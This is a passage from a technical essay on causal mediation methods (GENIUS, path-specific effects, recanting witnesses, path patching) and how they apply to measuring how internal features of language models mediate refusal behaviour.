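θ = E[(A − E[A]) (M − E[M | A]) Y] / E[(A − E[A]) (M − E[M | A]) M]

An ordinary regression of M on A gives β, and the indirect effect is NIE = θβ(a − a*). The PIE has the same value, because the conditions rule out any interaction between exposure and mediator. The method would therefore not apply to the earlier refusal example, where the feature had a larger effect in requests that mentioned a weapon.

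The idea comes from econometrics, where Lewbel (2012), in *Using Heteroscedasticity to Identify and Estimate Mismeasured and Endogenous Regressor Models*, proposed it for researchers who have no instrument (a variable that affects the outcome only through the regressor of interest). (Heteroscedasticity is variance that changes with another variable.) Tchetgen Tchetgen, Sun and Walter (2017), in *The GENIUS Approach to Robust Mendelian Randomization Inference*, extended it to Mendelian randomization, which uses genetic variants as instruments. For example, a variant that raises body mass index can help show whether body mass affects blood pressure, provided the variant has no other route to blood pressure. This condition often fails. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *GENIUS-MAWII*, mention a variant in the APOE region that is associated with body mass index but also with Alzheimer's disease,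 cholesterol and a marker of inflammation.

GENIUS ("G-Estimation under No Interaction with Unmeasured Selection") allows for these other routes. If A is the variant, M is body mass and Y is blood pressure, the other routes are the direct effect of A on Y. Mediation analysis always allows for a direct effect, so Fulcher and colleagues could adopt the formula for θ unchanged.

In Lewbel's version, the analyst regresses M on A, multiplies each residual by the centred exposure, A − E[A], and uses the product as an instrument for M. Ye and colleagues explain that the product of the centred exposure and a mean-zero function of U is uncorrelated with anything that depends on A alone or on U alone. This product would therefore be a valid instrument if U were observed, and the residual of M serves as a noisy substitute for the function of U.

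### A worked example

Let U, W and the outcome noise be standard normal, let A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let

M = A + U + e

Y = A + M − U − W + noise

where e has a standard deviation of 1 when A = 0 and 1.5 when A = 1. One unit of M raises Y by 1 and the exposure raises M by 1, so the true NIE is 1.

| | A = 0 | A = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of M | 2 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
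| Covariance of M and Y | 1 | 2.25 | 1.25 |

In both groups the covariance is 1 less than the variance, because U raises M and lowers Y. The ratio of the differences is 1.25/1.25 = 1, which is correct. A regression of Y on M and A uses the totals instead and gives 3.25/5.25, or about 0.62.

Fulcher and colleagues simulated this design with 2,000 data sets of 1,000 units each. With only U present, regression had a bias of −38.1%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 0.1% of data sets. GENIUS had a bias of 1.4%, and its intervals contained the true value in 95.1% of data sets. With both U and W present, regression did no better, while GENIUS had a bias of 1.8% and its intervals contained the true value in 95.5% of data sets.

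The preprint gives the spread of M as 0.5 + 0.5a. If this is a standard deviation, the regression bias would be about −62%. The values used here, 1 + 0.5a, reproduce the reported bias of −38.1%, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

The GENIUS correction reduces precision. Fulcher and colleagues report variances of 0.030 and 0.036 for GENIUS, compared with 0.007 for a regression that includes U and W. An analyst using GENIUS would therefore need roughly four or five times as much data for the same precision, although they describe it as only slightly less efficient. They advise against GENIUS when W is the only confounder, because the ordinary formula is then unbiased and has half the variance.

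The simulation satisfies every condition by construction. One condition fails if we add a term dMU to the outcome, so that each unit of M raises Y by 1 + dU. The mean of U is zero, so the true NIE is still 1. The covariance of M and Y stays at 1 in the unexposed group but becomes 2.25 + d in the exposed group, and GENIUS returns (1.25 + d)/1.25 = 1 + 0.8d. Regression gives about 0.62 + 0.19d. GENIUS is therefore less accurate than regression when d is above about 0.38 or below about −0.63.

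In this model, the error in θ equals d times β times the variance of U, divided by the change in the variance of M. A small change in variance therefore magnifies the error. If the standard deviation of e rose only from 1 to 1.1, the variance of M would change by 0.21 and the error would be about 4.8d. Sampling error grows in the same way. Ye and colleagues warn that weak instruments may be a bigger problem than usual for methods of this kind, and they compensate by pooling many genetic variants in their estimator.

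### Covariates and tests

Measured covariates can relax some of the conditions. Fulcher and colleagues allow C to change the mediator's effect on the outcome and both of the exposure's effects. For instance, if a feature matters more for requests in English than in other languages, the analyst can include language in C and average over it. But including C does not help if the mediator's effect varies with U or with the exposure.

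In the terms used here, Ye and colleagues advise including in C variables that are correlated with the exposure, variables that modify the exposure's direct effect on the outcome, and confounders of mediator and outcome that modify the exposure's effect on the mediator. But variables that modify the exposure's effect on the mediator without affecting the outcome are often the reason the exposure changes the mediator's variance. Adjusting for them therefore weakens the method, and adjusting for all of them can make θ impossible to recover.

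In a language model, adjusting for the whole prompt would leave M with no variance, so the analyst has to adjust only for the properties of the prompt that affect the output without going through M. Identifying those properties requires much of the knowledge that the analysis was meant to supply.

Some of the conditions can be tested from a log. Baum and Lewbel (2019), in *Advice on using heteroscedasticity based identification*, recommend the Breusch–Pagan test for the variance condition. It checks whether the squared residuals from regressing M on A are correlated with A. Here the analyst hopes to reject constant variance.

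Another requirement is that the variance of U not change with the exposure A, which follows if U is independent of A. The Pagan-Hall test can be used to check for changing variance in the errors of the outcome equation. Finding none supports the requirement, but any change may come from either U or harmless outcome noise, and the test cannot separate the two.

With several exposures, or one that has three or more levels, researchers can also check whether different comparisons give the same θ, as they should. If the estimates differ, something is wrong, but Baum and Lewbel point out that they can also agree on a wrong value. They know of no direct test for the assumption that a shared factor enters both equations additively, and say that researchers must defend it by theory. They also warn that this structure generally fails when the mediator or the outcome is discrete. Recording the probability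 of refusal is therefore more useful here than recording only whether the model refused.

### Upstream features as confounders

Inside a network, U is typically an upstream feature, computed by earlier layers. It influences M, and the residual stream also carries it to the output along a path that bypasses M. If U responds only to the template, as tone does in the example, balancing the templates makes it independent of the exposure. But many of the upstream features that matter will respond to the exposure. An early feature for violence, for instance, is likely to be more active when the request mentions a weapon, and it may well affect both a later feature and the refusal.

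To see what this does to the estimate, make both equations linear in U:

M = βA + κU + e

Y = τA + θM + ηU + noise

Let v(a) be the variance of U when the exposure is a. The covariance of M and Y within an exposure group is now θ · Var(M | a) + κη · v(a), so GENIUS returns

θ + κη · [v(a) − v(a*)] / [Var(M | a) − Var(M | a*)]

The exposure can shift U's mean by any amount without affecting the estimate, but a change in U's variance leaves an error. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the covariance between U's contributions to the mediator and to the outcome must be the same at every exposure level, but U's mean can vary.

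The error can be as large as the effect. In the worked example, the exposure raised the variance of e from 1 to 2.25. Suppose instead that e has a variance of 1 in both groups and the exposure raises the variance of U from 1 to 2.25. The variance of M is still 2 in one group and 3.25 in the other, so the variance test gives the same encouraging result. But the covariance of M and Y is 1 in both groups, and GENIUS returns 0 for a true effect of 1. Regression gives 0.38, also wrong but closer.

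The NIE depends on the exposure's effect on the mediator as well as on θ, so it can be wrong even when θ is right. A shift in U's mean changes what the regression of M on A measures. If the exposure caused the shift, the regression gives the exposure's whole effect on M, including the part that passes through U. The NIE requires this whole effect because it covers both A→M→Y and A→U→M→Y. In this case U is a recanting witness, and the NIE is identified only because the model is linear and has no interactions. In a log of real requests, U may instead differ between exposure groups because people who write about weapons also tend to write in a more hostile tone. The regression's estimate of the weapon's effect then includes some of the effect of tone, which makes the NIE wrong.

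Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues suggest that the extra variance in M could arise because the exposure affects the mediator more in some units than in others, for reasons independent of U. For requests that mention weapons, an obvious reason is that the weapons differ. "Rifle" may activate the feature strongly and "penknife" only weakly, while the harmless objects in the baseline requests hardly activate it, so M varies more under exposure. But the kind of weapon probably also affects refusal through paths that bypass the feature, in which case it belongs in U, and the variance of U changes with the exposure. GENIUS requires extra variation that reaches the output only through M. This is close to the requirement for an ordinary instrument, but it applies to whatever makes the exposure's effect uneven rather than to the exposure itself.

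A researcher who can rerun the model can check this directly:

1. Run every prompt once normally and record M.
2. Run it again with M patched to one fixed value, the same for all prompts, and record the output. The differences in output between prompts now come entirely from the bypass.
3. Within each exposure group, compute the covariance between the recorded M and the patched output.

If the mediator's effect is constant, the error in GENIUS equals the difference between these covariances divided by the difference in the variance of M. Like the tests for W, this check is mainly useful before applying the method to similar records that nobody can rerun.

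### Sparse features

Sparse features usually meet the variance condition. For a feature that is either on or off, the variance is π(1 − π), where π is the share of prompts on which it is on. A feature that is on for 80% of exposed prompts and 30% of baseline prompts has variances of 0.16 and 0.21. The condition fails when the two frequencies add up to 1, as Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues note. A feature with frequencies of 80% and 20% has a variance of 0.16 in both groups, even though the exposure strongly affects it. An SAE latent that is nearly always zero at baseline and often positive under exposure will show a large change in variance.

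If U is sparse, the exposure can hardly change its mean without also changing its variance. For example, an upstream feature that is on for 10% of baseline prompts and 50% of exposed ones has variances of 0.09 and 0.25. The helpful case, where only the mean shifts, will therefore be rare. It is more plausible when U is a probe score, which can move up or down without being cut off at zero.

If M is sparse, U is unlikely to have the same effect on it in both exposure groups. For example, if a latent is zero on every baseline prompt, U has no effect on it there but may affect it a good deal once the exposure is active. The baseline variance and covariance are then both zero, so GENIUS reduces to the ordinary regression slope among exposed prompts and removes none of the confounding.

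The problem remains when the latent is occasionally active at baseline. Many SAEs compute a latent by taking a weighted sum of activations and replacing negative values with zero. Suppose the weighted sum is a constant plus U plus e, with U and e both standard normal, and Y = A + M − U. The constants are set so that the latent is active on 5% of baseline prompts and 50% of exposed ones. The covariance of M and U equals the share of prompts on which the latent is active, so it is 0.05 at baseline and 0.5 under exposure. The variance of M is about 0.03 at baseline and 0.68 under exposure. With equal numbers of baseline and exposed prompts, regression estimates the effect of M as 0.23 when the true effect is 1, and GENIUS estimates it as 0.31. A test would easily detect the large change in variance, but GENIUS corrects very little of the bias.

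### Direct effects, interactions and on–off mediators

Sun and Ye (2020), in *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, build on Fulcher's result to identify the direct effect as well. In the simplest case, the exposure is randomised, so the difference in mean outcomes equals the total effect, and subtracting θβ gives the NDE. This works when U is present but not when W is, because W confounds the total effect.

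Sun and Ye are mainly concerned with robustness to errors in modelling the covariates, C. Fulcher's estimator needs correct models of how the exposure and the mediator each depend on C. Sun and Ye add models of how the outcome and the confounding covariance depend on C. Their estimates are consistent if any one of three sets of models is correct: exposure and outcome; exposure and mediator; or outcome, mediator and covariance. In 1,000 simulated data sets of 800 units, the two estimators performed about equally well when the exposure and mediator models were correct. When one of those models was wrong, Sun and Ye's estimator had noticeably less bias. This added robustness does not extend to an interaction with U.

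Sun and Ye applied the method to a March 2020 survey of 527 health care workers in Anqing, China. The exposure was above-median confidence in their ability to cope, the mediator was symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and the outcome was fatigue. The Breusch–Pagan test strongly rejected constant variance (p ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁷). Ordinary regression gave an indirect effect of −0.273 ± 0.084, which suggests that confidence reduces fatigue by reducing stress symptoms. Sun and Ye's method gave 0.066 ± 0.308.

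They conclude that the data cannot rule out an indirect effect of zero once one allows for unmeasured causes of both stress and fatigue. The data also cannot rule out a moderate negative effect, since the new interval extends to about −0.24 and overlaps with the old one. The new interval is more than three times as wide as the old one, even though the evidence for changing variance is overwhelming.

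Sun and Ye also show how to include an interaction between exposure and mediator. If each unit of M raises the outcome by θ + ζA, the NIE is β(θ + ζa)(a − a*) and the PIE is β(θ + ζa*)(a − a*). The interaction adds a fourth unknown, but the method provides only three equations when the exposure is binary, so the analyst needs a measured covariate that supplies additional, non-redundant equations.

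For a mediator that is on or off, they replace the additive condition with a multiplicative one, which may suit sparse features better. The exposure must multiply the probability that M is on by the same factor at every value of U. Suppose an upstream feature U is on for half of prompts, independently of the exposure. The exposure triples the frequency of M, from 10% to 30% when U is off and from 20% to 60% when U is on. The refusal rate is 0.1, plus 0.3 if M is on and another 0.4 if U is on.

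| Method | Estimated effect of M on refusal |
|---|---|
| True value | 0.30 |
| Regression on M and A | 0.41 |
| GENIUS with the additive condition | 0.47 |
| GENIUS with the multiplicative condition | 0.30 |

The multiplicative version divides M by three in the exposed group before computing its covariances with Y and with the original M, which makes the confounding term equal in the two groups again. It needs the frequency of M to change, but not the variance. But it still requires U to be independent of the exposure, and it cannot handle a feature that is never on at baseline, since no factor can turn zero into a positive frequency. The analyst also has to know whether the additive or the multiplicative condition holds. In this example, assuming the additive condition gives a worse answer than ignoring the confounder.

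### Several mediators at once

Researchers often want the effect that passes through a group of features together. Wickramarachchi, Lim and Sun (2022), in *Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators under Unmeasured Mediator-Outcome Confounding*, extend the method to this case. With a binary exposure and no covariates, let Σ(a) be the matrix of variances and covariances of the mediators when the exposure is a, and c(a) the list of their covariances with Y. The mediators' effects on the outcome are then

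θ = [Σ(a) − Σ(a*)]⁻¹ [c(a) − c(a*)]

The joint indirect effect is the sum, over all the mediators, of each mediator's θ times the exposure's effect on that mediator. The mediators may be correlated in any way, and an analyst who has recorded an upstream feature can include it as one of them. The feature then no longer counts as unmeasured, but the result describes the whole group of mediators rather than M alone.

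The variance condition becomes the requirement that the matrix Σ(a) − Σ(a*) has an inverse. If the exposure leaves one latent's variance and all its covariances unchanged, the matrix has a row of zeros and therefore no inverse. It also has no inverse if the exposure changes the latents' joint variation along only a few directions. With thousands of latents, many of which don't respond to a given exposure, an analyst would have to select a small group first.

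Wickramarachchi and colleagues tested the method on three mediators, in simulations where the exposure multiplied the entire matrix by 3 or by 6, which guarantees that the inverse exists. With 400 units, a threefold increase and no confounding, the estimate of the indirect effect had a bias of 0.021 (the true value was 3.76) and a standard deviation of 0.415, compared with 0.378 for regression. The standard deviation for the direct effect was 0.268, twice the 0.134 for regression.

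When there are several mediators, another approach is to use their correlations, which contain information about U. In *Mediation pathway selection with unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, Shuai, Liu and colleagues (2023) subtract from each mediator the part that the exposure and covariates predict. They assume that the mediators do not affect one another, so any correlation among the remainders must come from shared confounders. They then use a weighted sum of the remainders as a proxy for U in the outcome regression.

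Each unmeasured confounder must affect at least three mediators. At least one mediator must also depend nonlinearly on the exposure and covariates, for example through an interaction between them, because otherwise the proxy is a linear combination of variables already in the regression. In one of their examples, only the first of three mediators depends on such an interaction, and their method works. The method of Wickramarachchi and colleagues fails there because the exposure doesn't change the variance of any mediator.

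Features in the same layer fit part of this description. An SAE usually computes its latents in parallel from one activation vector, so latents in the same layer don't affect each other, whereas features in different layers often do. The assumption that a few shared factors explain all the remaining correlation is harder to justify. Latents in one layer respond to the same text, and every property of the text that affects two of them and is missing from C is another confounder, which must affect at least three latents. The outcome must also be linear in the mediators and in U, so this approach avoids the variance condition but still requires that nothing interacts with the confounder.

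## Separating paths that share an upstream feature

An upstream feature that responds to the exposure can prevent identification even when the researcher has measured it perfectly. Call this feature L. The exposure A affects L, L affects both the mediator M and the outcome Y, and M affects Y. A may also affect M and Y directly, so there are four routes from A to Y:

- A→Y
- A→L→Y
- A→M→Y
- A→L→M→Y

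In the refusal example, L might be an early feature for violence, M a later feature for dangerous requests, and Y the probability of refusal. As in the job-search example, the NIE and the PIE through M each combine the last two routes, but a researcher may want the effect along only one, such as the route through the violence feature and then M. We assume from here on that there is no unmeasured confounding.

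### Why measuring the shared feature is not enough

The NIE compares Y(a) with Y(a, M(a*)). Written out in full, the latter is

Y(a, L(a), M(a*, L(a*)))

L takes its active value where it affects the outcome directly and its baseline value where it affects M. Steen and Vansteelandt show that, if the variables have independent errors, the mean of this outcome is the sum over l, l′ and m of

E[Y | A = a, L = l, M = m] · P(M = m | A = a*, L = l′) · P(L(a) = l, L(a*) = l′)

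We can estimate the first two factors from data. The third is the share of units in which L would be l with the exposure and l′ without it, and we never observe both values for the same unit in a trial. Ordinary adjustment for L does not help, because holding L fixed blocks the path A→L→M→Y, which is part of the effect.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out which path-specific effects have this problem. They define such an effect by choosing which arrows of the graph to keep. Every other arrow is blocked, meaning that the receiving variable gets the value the sending variable would have had at baseline. Experiments cannot identify the effect if kept arrows lead from the exposure to a variable that reaches the outcome both by a route of kept arrows and by a route with a blocked arrow. This variable is called the recanting witness because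 it would have to "testify" to one exposure level on one route and take that back on the other. The effect is identified if there is no such variable and no unmeasured confounding.

Their example is AZT, an HIV drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. The drug, the pneumonia and both treatments affect survival directly, but the headaches do not. To study how AZT combines with antibiotics, one might ask what would happen if patients took AZT but received only the antibiotics they would have needed without it. No experiment can answer this question, because pneumonia would have to take its active value in its effect on survival and its baseline value in its effect on antibiotics. An experiment can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and can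 therefore take their baseline value.

Avin and colleagues also prove that every path-specific effect without a recanting witness is equivalent to one in which the exposure is active along some of the arrows leaving it and at baseline along the others. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation that uses no nested counterfactuals and that future randomised trials could test. The theory agrees closely with the definitions based on nested counterfactuals except where there is a recanting witness.

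### Two models that give the same data

Avin and colleagues prove their result with two small models. In both, M copies L, and Y is 1 if L is 1, if M is 1 or if a fair coin lands heads. The exposure affects M and Y only through L. There are three equally common types of unit, and the models differ only in how the exposure changes L in each type:

| Type | Model 1: L(a*) | Model 1: L(a) | Model 2: L(a*) | Model 2: L(a) |
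|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, L is 1 in two thirds of units at baseline and in one third under exposure. Recordings from the two models therefore look the same, as do the results of every experiment that sets one or more of A, L and M. The total effect is −1/6 in both.

The effect along A→L→M→Y with everything else at baseline is the PIE here. Y(a*, M(a)) is 1 if L(a*) is 1, if L(a) is 1 or if the coin lands heads. In Model 1, every type has a 1 in at least one of its two columns, so the mean is 1. In Model 2, type 3 has a 0 in both columns, so its outcome depends on the coin and the mean is 5/6. Subtracting the baseline mean, which is 5/6 in both models, gives a path-specific effect of 1/6 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2. The NIE also differs between the models, at −1/3 in Model 1 and −1/6 in Model 2.

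More data of the same kind would not help, but an assumption about L could. If the exposure does not raise L in any unit, only Model 2 is possible. If L is a continuous score and the exposure shifts it by the same amount in every unit, L(a*) determines L(a), which again supplies the missing factor.

### Shared features in a transformer

Every attention head and MLP has a bypass, so anything in the residual stream that responds to the exposure can reach the output both through the component and around it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that the residual stream guarantees a recanting witness for every mediator.

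A shared upstream feature is normal for attention heads, neurons and latents, with a few exceptions. If the mediator is the whole residual stream at one layer, at every token position, no path bypasses it, and patching it transfers the entire effect. An attention head in the first layer reads only the encoded tokens, so only the prompt is upstream of it.

A log of natural prompts has the same limitation as a trial, because each request appears with only one level of the exposure. Matched prompts avoid this limitation. If a researcher records activations for two versions of each template, one with a weapon and one with a harmless object, the recordings contain both L(a) and L(a*) for that template. This supplies the missing factor and would distinguish Model 1 from Model 2 without any patching. But the rest of the formula still requires independent errors, an assumption that is hard to defend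 for prompts.

### When the shared feature and the mediator do not interact

The missing factor doesn't matter if L and M contribute additively to the outcome. Suppose that, at a given exposure level, the mean outcome is the sum of a part that depends on L and a part that depends on M:

E[Y | A = a, L = l, M = m] = g(a, l) + h(a, m)

Substituting this into the earlier formula gives

E[Y(a, M(a*))] = Σₗ g(a, l) · P(L = l | A = a) + Σₘ h(a, m) · P(M = m | A = a*)

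Each term now contains L under only one exposure level, so the joint distribution of L(a) and L(a*) drops out. The mean of Y(a) has the same first term, and subtracting gives

NIE = Σₘ h(a, m) · [P(M = m | A = a) − P(M = m | A = a*)]

The analyst can estimate h, up to a constant that cancels, by comparing outcomes at different values of M among units with the same A and L.

The "or" rule for Y in Avin's two models is an interaction because M makes no difference when L is already 1. If the probability that Y is 1 were instead 0.2 + 0.3L + 0.3M, the baseline mean would be 0.6 and the mean of Y(a*, M(a)) would be 0.5 in both models. The PIE would therefore be −0.1 in both, even though different units respond to the exposure in each.

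Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele prove in *On Identification of Natural Direct Effects when a Confounder of the Mediator* (2012, published in *Epidemiology* in 2014) that natural direct effects are identified under this condition. L can be continuous or have any number of levels, and the exposure can raise L in some units and lower it in others. The exposure may also interact with both L and M.

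Robins proposed a different condition in 2003. For each individual, the exposure's effect on the outcome must be the same at every fixed value of the mediator. The natural direct effect then equals the controlled direct effect, which an experiment can measure, and subtracting it from the total effect gives the NIE.

Robins's no-interaction condition would not be enough if it held only on average. In both of the populations described earlier, under the active exposure, half the people do well only with the mediator on and half only with it off. If nobody does well at baseline, the exposure raises the mean outcome by 0.5 at either value of the mediator, so there is no interaction in the means. But exposure and mediator interact in every individual, and the natural effects in the two populations still differ by the full range of the outcome. Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele can use means because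 they still assume independent errors, which rules out such hidden differences between individuals.

An analyst who has recorded L can test their condition by checking whether M has the same effect on the outcome at different values of L within an exposure group. Data on average outcomes can refute Robins's condition but can't confirm it. In a transformer, L and M both add to the residual stream, but later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum, so their effects on the outcome may not be additive. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured large interactions between some components of GPT-2 and the rest of the model (see the next section).

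### Two mediators in order

Some routes are identified even if L and M interact. Zhou and Wodtke (2025), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, treat L and M as two mediators in causal order. They let the exposure have one level for L, another for M and another for the outcome, written a₁, a₂ and a₃. Leaving out covariates, the mean outcome is the sum over l and m of

E[Y | A = a₃, L = l, M = m] · P(M = m | A = a₂, L = l) · P(L = l | A = a₁)

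L has only one value here, which it passes on to both M and Y. Switching the three levels from baseline to active one at a time, starting with a₃, splits the total effect into three parts:

- switching a₃ gives the effect along A→Y
- switching a₂ gives the effect along A→M→Y
- switching a₁ gives the combined effect along A→L→Y and A→L→M→Y

Under the assumptions already made, no unmeasured confounding and cross-world independence, the data identify the whole effect through L. They don't identify the whole effect through M, because that would require separating A→L→M→Y from A→L→Y. The effect through L is −1/6 in both of Avin's models. In Model 1, A→L→M→Y contributes 1/6 and A→L→Y contributes −1/3, while in Model 2 they contribute 0 and −1/6.

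If each of K ordered mediators can affect all the later ones, there are 2ᴷ routes, but this method splits the effect into only K + 1 parts. With ten features, that is 1,024 routes and 11 parts. *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways* (Kundu, Chen and Song, 2026) defines all four effects for two mediators. For longer chains, it requires each mediator to have the same exposure level wherever it appears, which excludes recanting witnesses.

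### Replacing the missing value with a random draw

Another option is to estimate a different quantity. An interventional indirect effect replaces each unit's own mediator value with a random draw from the mediator's distribution among similar units. Let G(a) be a draw from the distribution of M under the active exposure, and G(a*) a draw from its distribution at baseline. The effect is

E[Y(a, G(a))] − E[Y(a, G(a*))]

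Because the draw is independent of the unit's own L, the analysis doesn't require the joint distribution of L(a) and L(a*). Zhou and Wodtke recommend these effects for studying one mediator when an earlier mediator confounds its relationship with the outcome.

The main objection is that an interventional indirect effect can be non-zero when no individual has an indirect effect, a result that Boileau and colleagues attribute to Miles (2023). Suppose L is on in half of all prompts, whether or not they mention a weapon. In these prompts, mentioning a weapon turns M on, but M does not affect the output. In the other half, M stays off, though it would cause a refusal if it were on. Mentioning a weapon therefore never causes a refusal through M. But when prompts mention a weapon, drawing M at random turns it on in half of them, including half of those where it causes a refusal. The interventional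 effect is therefore 0.25.

An analyst who knew that the exposure does not affect L could draw M from prompts with the same L, and would correctly get zero. This fix is not available if the exposure might affect L. Patching experiments that take the mediator's value from a randomly chosen prompt instead of a matched one also compute an interventional effect, so the objection applies to them too.

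Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, examine a newer substitute, which Díaz proposed in 2023. It keeps the unit's own L on one route and uses a random draw, the "recanting twin", on the other. Let T(a*) be a draw from the baseline distribution of L. The twin effect for A→L→M→Y is

E[Y(a*, T(a*), M(a, L(a)))] − E[Y(a*, T(a*), M(a, L(a*)))]

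The twin effects for A→Y and A→M→Y are the same as the natural ones. A fifth term makes the parts add up to the total effect. According to Le and colleagues, a twin effect is zero when its route plays no role in any individual, for example because one of its arrows is missing. All the twin effects are zero in the example with the 0.25. The twin effects equal the natural effects if L and M do not interact in a linear outcome model.

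When L and M interact, the twin effect can have the wrong sign. In both of Avin's models, the twin effect for A→L→M→Y is 8/9 − 17/18 = −1/18, but the natural effect is 1/6 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2. The fifth term is zero in both models, so checking it would not reveal the error. Le and colleagues likewise found in simulations that the size of this term did not predict disagreements.

Those simulations covered settings in which effects could have opposite signs in different individuals. In the four scenarios with a continuous mediator, twin and natural effects ranked the routes differently in 37.5% to 59.7% of settings and gave A→L→M→Y different signs in 18.4% to 36.7%. The rankings differed more often as the correlation between L(a*) and L(a) became more negative, and in Model 1 this correlation is −1.

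### Path patching

With access to the model, a researcher needs neither the substitutes nor the no-interaction condition, because different parts of the network can receive values from different prompts. This is path patching. To compute the effect along A→M→Y alone:

1. Run the baseline prompt and save L(a*) and the output.
2. Run the active prompt with L overwritten by L(a*), and save the mediator's value. This is M(a, L(a*)).
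3. Run the baseline prompt again with M overwritten by that value. The output is Y(a*, L(a*), M(a, L(a*))).
4. Subtract the baseline output.

For A→L→M→Y, step 2 instead uses the baseline prompt with L overwritten with its active value, L(a). Ordinary activation patching of M cannot separate the two paths, because the value it inserts reflects both A's direct effect on M and A's effect through L.

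The definition of Avin and colleagues also works as a general procedure. The researcher saves all activations from a baseline run, then starts a modified run on the active prompt. Each component receives values from the modified run along kept arrows and saved values along blocked ones. This is practical because the residual stream is a sum. To block the arrow from L to M, the researcher subtracts L's current contribution from M's input and adds the saved one. Other components still read the unedited stream.

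If the types in Avin's example were prompts, path patching would return 1/6 for Model 1 and 0 for Model 2. Like ordinary activation patching, it requires no cross-world assumption.

The researcher still has to decide which effect to compute. If a third component lies between L and M, the arrow from L to M may or may not include the effect that passes through that component. With two mediators, the researcher can also measure the effect along A→L→M→Y with each of the other three routes either active or at baseline. This gives eight possible backgrounds, and the effect can differ between them if the routes interact.

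### Routes between learned features

Path patching computes effects between components of the network's architecture. A researcher can also edit an SAE latent for one downstream component and leave it unchanged for the others. As with ordinary patching, this gives the exact effect of the edit, but it identifies the effect along the path through "the violence feature" only if the latent captures the whole feature.

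Suppose effects are additive, and the true effect is 0.20 along the route through the violence feature and then M, and 0.05 along the route that reaches M without the feature. If the chosen latent carries only 70% of the violence feature's influence on M, path patching will give 0.14 for the first route and 0.11 for the second, because the other 30% still reaches M when the researcher holds the latent at baseline. That remainder may be in other latents or in the SAE's error. The total through M is still 0.25, but a second SAE that divided the feature differently would give another split. Researchers couldn't tell from these calculations which split belongs to the concept, since each is correct for its own latent.

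It may also be unclear whether L and M are different features. The residual stream carries information forward, so a latent in layer 10 may represent the same thing as one in layer 5. M would then be a copy of L, as in Avin's models. Path patching would separate the components that read the feature before layer 10 from those that read it later. These routes through the network really are different, but it would be a mistake to describe the difference as one concept acting through another.

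Blocked arrows are similarly ambiguous. The architecture determines which connections are possible between two components, but an arrow between latents in distant layers stands for all the computation in between, including features the researcher has not named. If one of these features responds to the exposure and affects both M and the output, it is another recanting witness. Patching still gives a definite result for the chosen latents, but a researcher with only recordings would have to include this feature in L or assume it does not interact with M. A latent that captures L only in part is better treated as a proxy for L, and identification with proxies requires further assumptions, discussed later.

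## Whether the effects of internal features add up

Many of the results so far assume that the mediator has the same effect whatever else is happening in the model. This is usually called "no interaction", but the term covers several different conditions, and evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the others.

### Three conditions with one name

In a network with fixed weights, a variable that affects the output without changing the mediator M must act through the bypass. Every no-interaction condition requires M's mean effect on the output to stay the same when the content of the bypass changes. The conditions differ in what causes the bypass content to change.

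| Cause of the change | What must stay the same | Result that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| W, a confounder of exposure and outcome | M's effect among prompts with the same exposure | The mediation formula gives the NIE and PIE despite W |
| U, a confounder of mediator and outcome | M's effect at every value of U | GENIUS recovers M's effect from the change in its variance |
| The exposure itself | M's effect with the rest of the model in its active or its baseline state | The NIE equals the PIE; GENIUS also needs this |

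When W is the only confounder, Fulcher and colleagues allow the exposure to interact with M in any way, so a large mediated interaction (INT) does not invalidate their result. GENIUS requires that M interact with neither U nor the exposure, so INT must be zero on average. The condition for a shared upstream feature L resembles the one for W, because the exposure stays fixed while L varies.

Suppose a model's refusal score is M × K + V, where K is 1 if the request names a weapon and V is 1 if it mentions a novel. M interacts with the exposure, K, but not with V. An analyst who had not measured V could still get the NIE from the mediation formula, but could not use GENIUS. If the score were M × V + K, INT would be zero, and the mediation formula would fail whenever mentions of novels and weapons tended to occur together.

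Nearly all measurements on language models concern M's interaction with the exposure. They are directly relevant to GENIUS and to whether a component has one indirect effect or two. They are evidence about interactions with W and U only to the extent that a model that combines M nonlinearly with the exposure is likely to do so with other variables.

### Logits and probabilities

Whether effects add also depends on how we measure the output. Suppose that M and the bypass each add exactly 2 to the logit of refusal, so there is no interaction in logits. The effects of M on the probability of refusal depend on the starting point:

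| Baseline logit | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| −2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.10 | −0.28 |

The probability of refusal rises slowly near 0 and 1 and quickly in between. The same feature can therefore seem to depend on the rest of the prompt, act independently of it, or duplicate its effect, depending only on how likely refusal already was.

Vig and colleagues found that some components amplify one another's effects, but the scale they used may explain part of this result. They measured effects as proportional changes in the ratio of two words' probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the two words' logits, so effects that add in logits multiply in the ratio. If two components each double the ratio and don't interact in logits, together they quadruple it. Each has a proportional effect of 1 on its own, but their combined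 effect is 3.

Researchers usually study circuits using logit differences, because effects on these come closer to adding up. An analyst who wants the effect on the refusal rate needs effects on the rate itself to add up, and a test in logits does not establish that.

### Measuring the interaction with four runs

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues made the most detailed study of INT in transformers. For each pair of prompts, they measure it with the two ordinary and two patched runs introduced earlier. Denoising yields the PIE and noising the NIE, and subtracting the PIE from the NIE gives

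INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a*)) − Y(a*, M(a)) + Y(a*)

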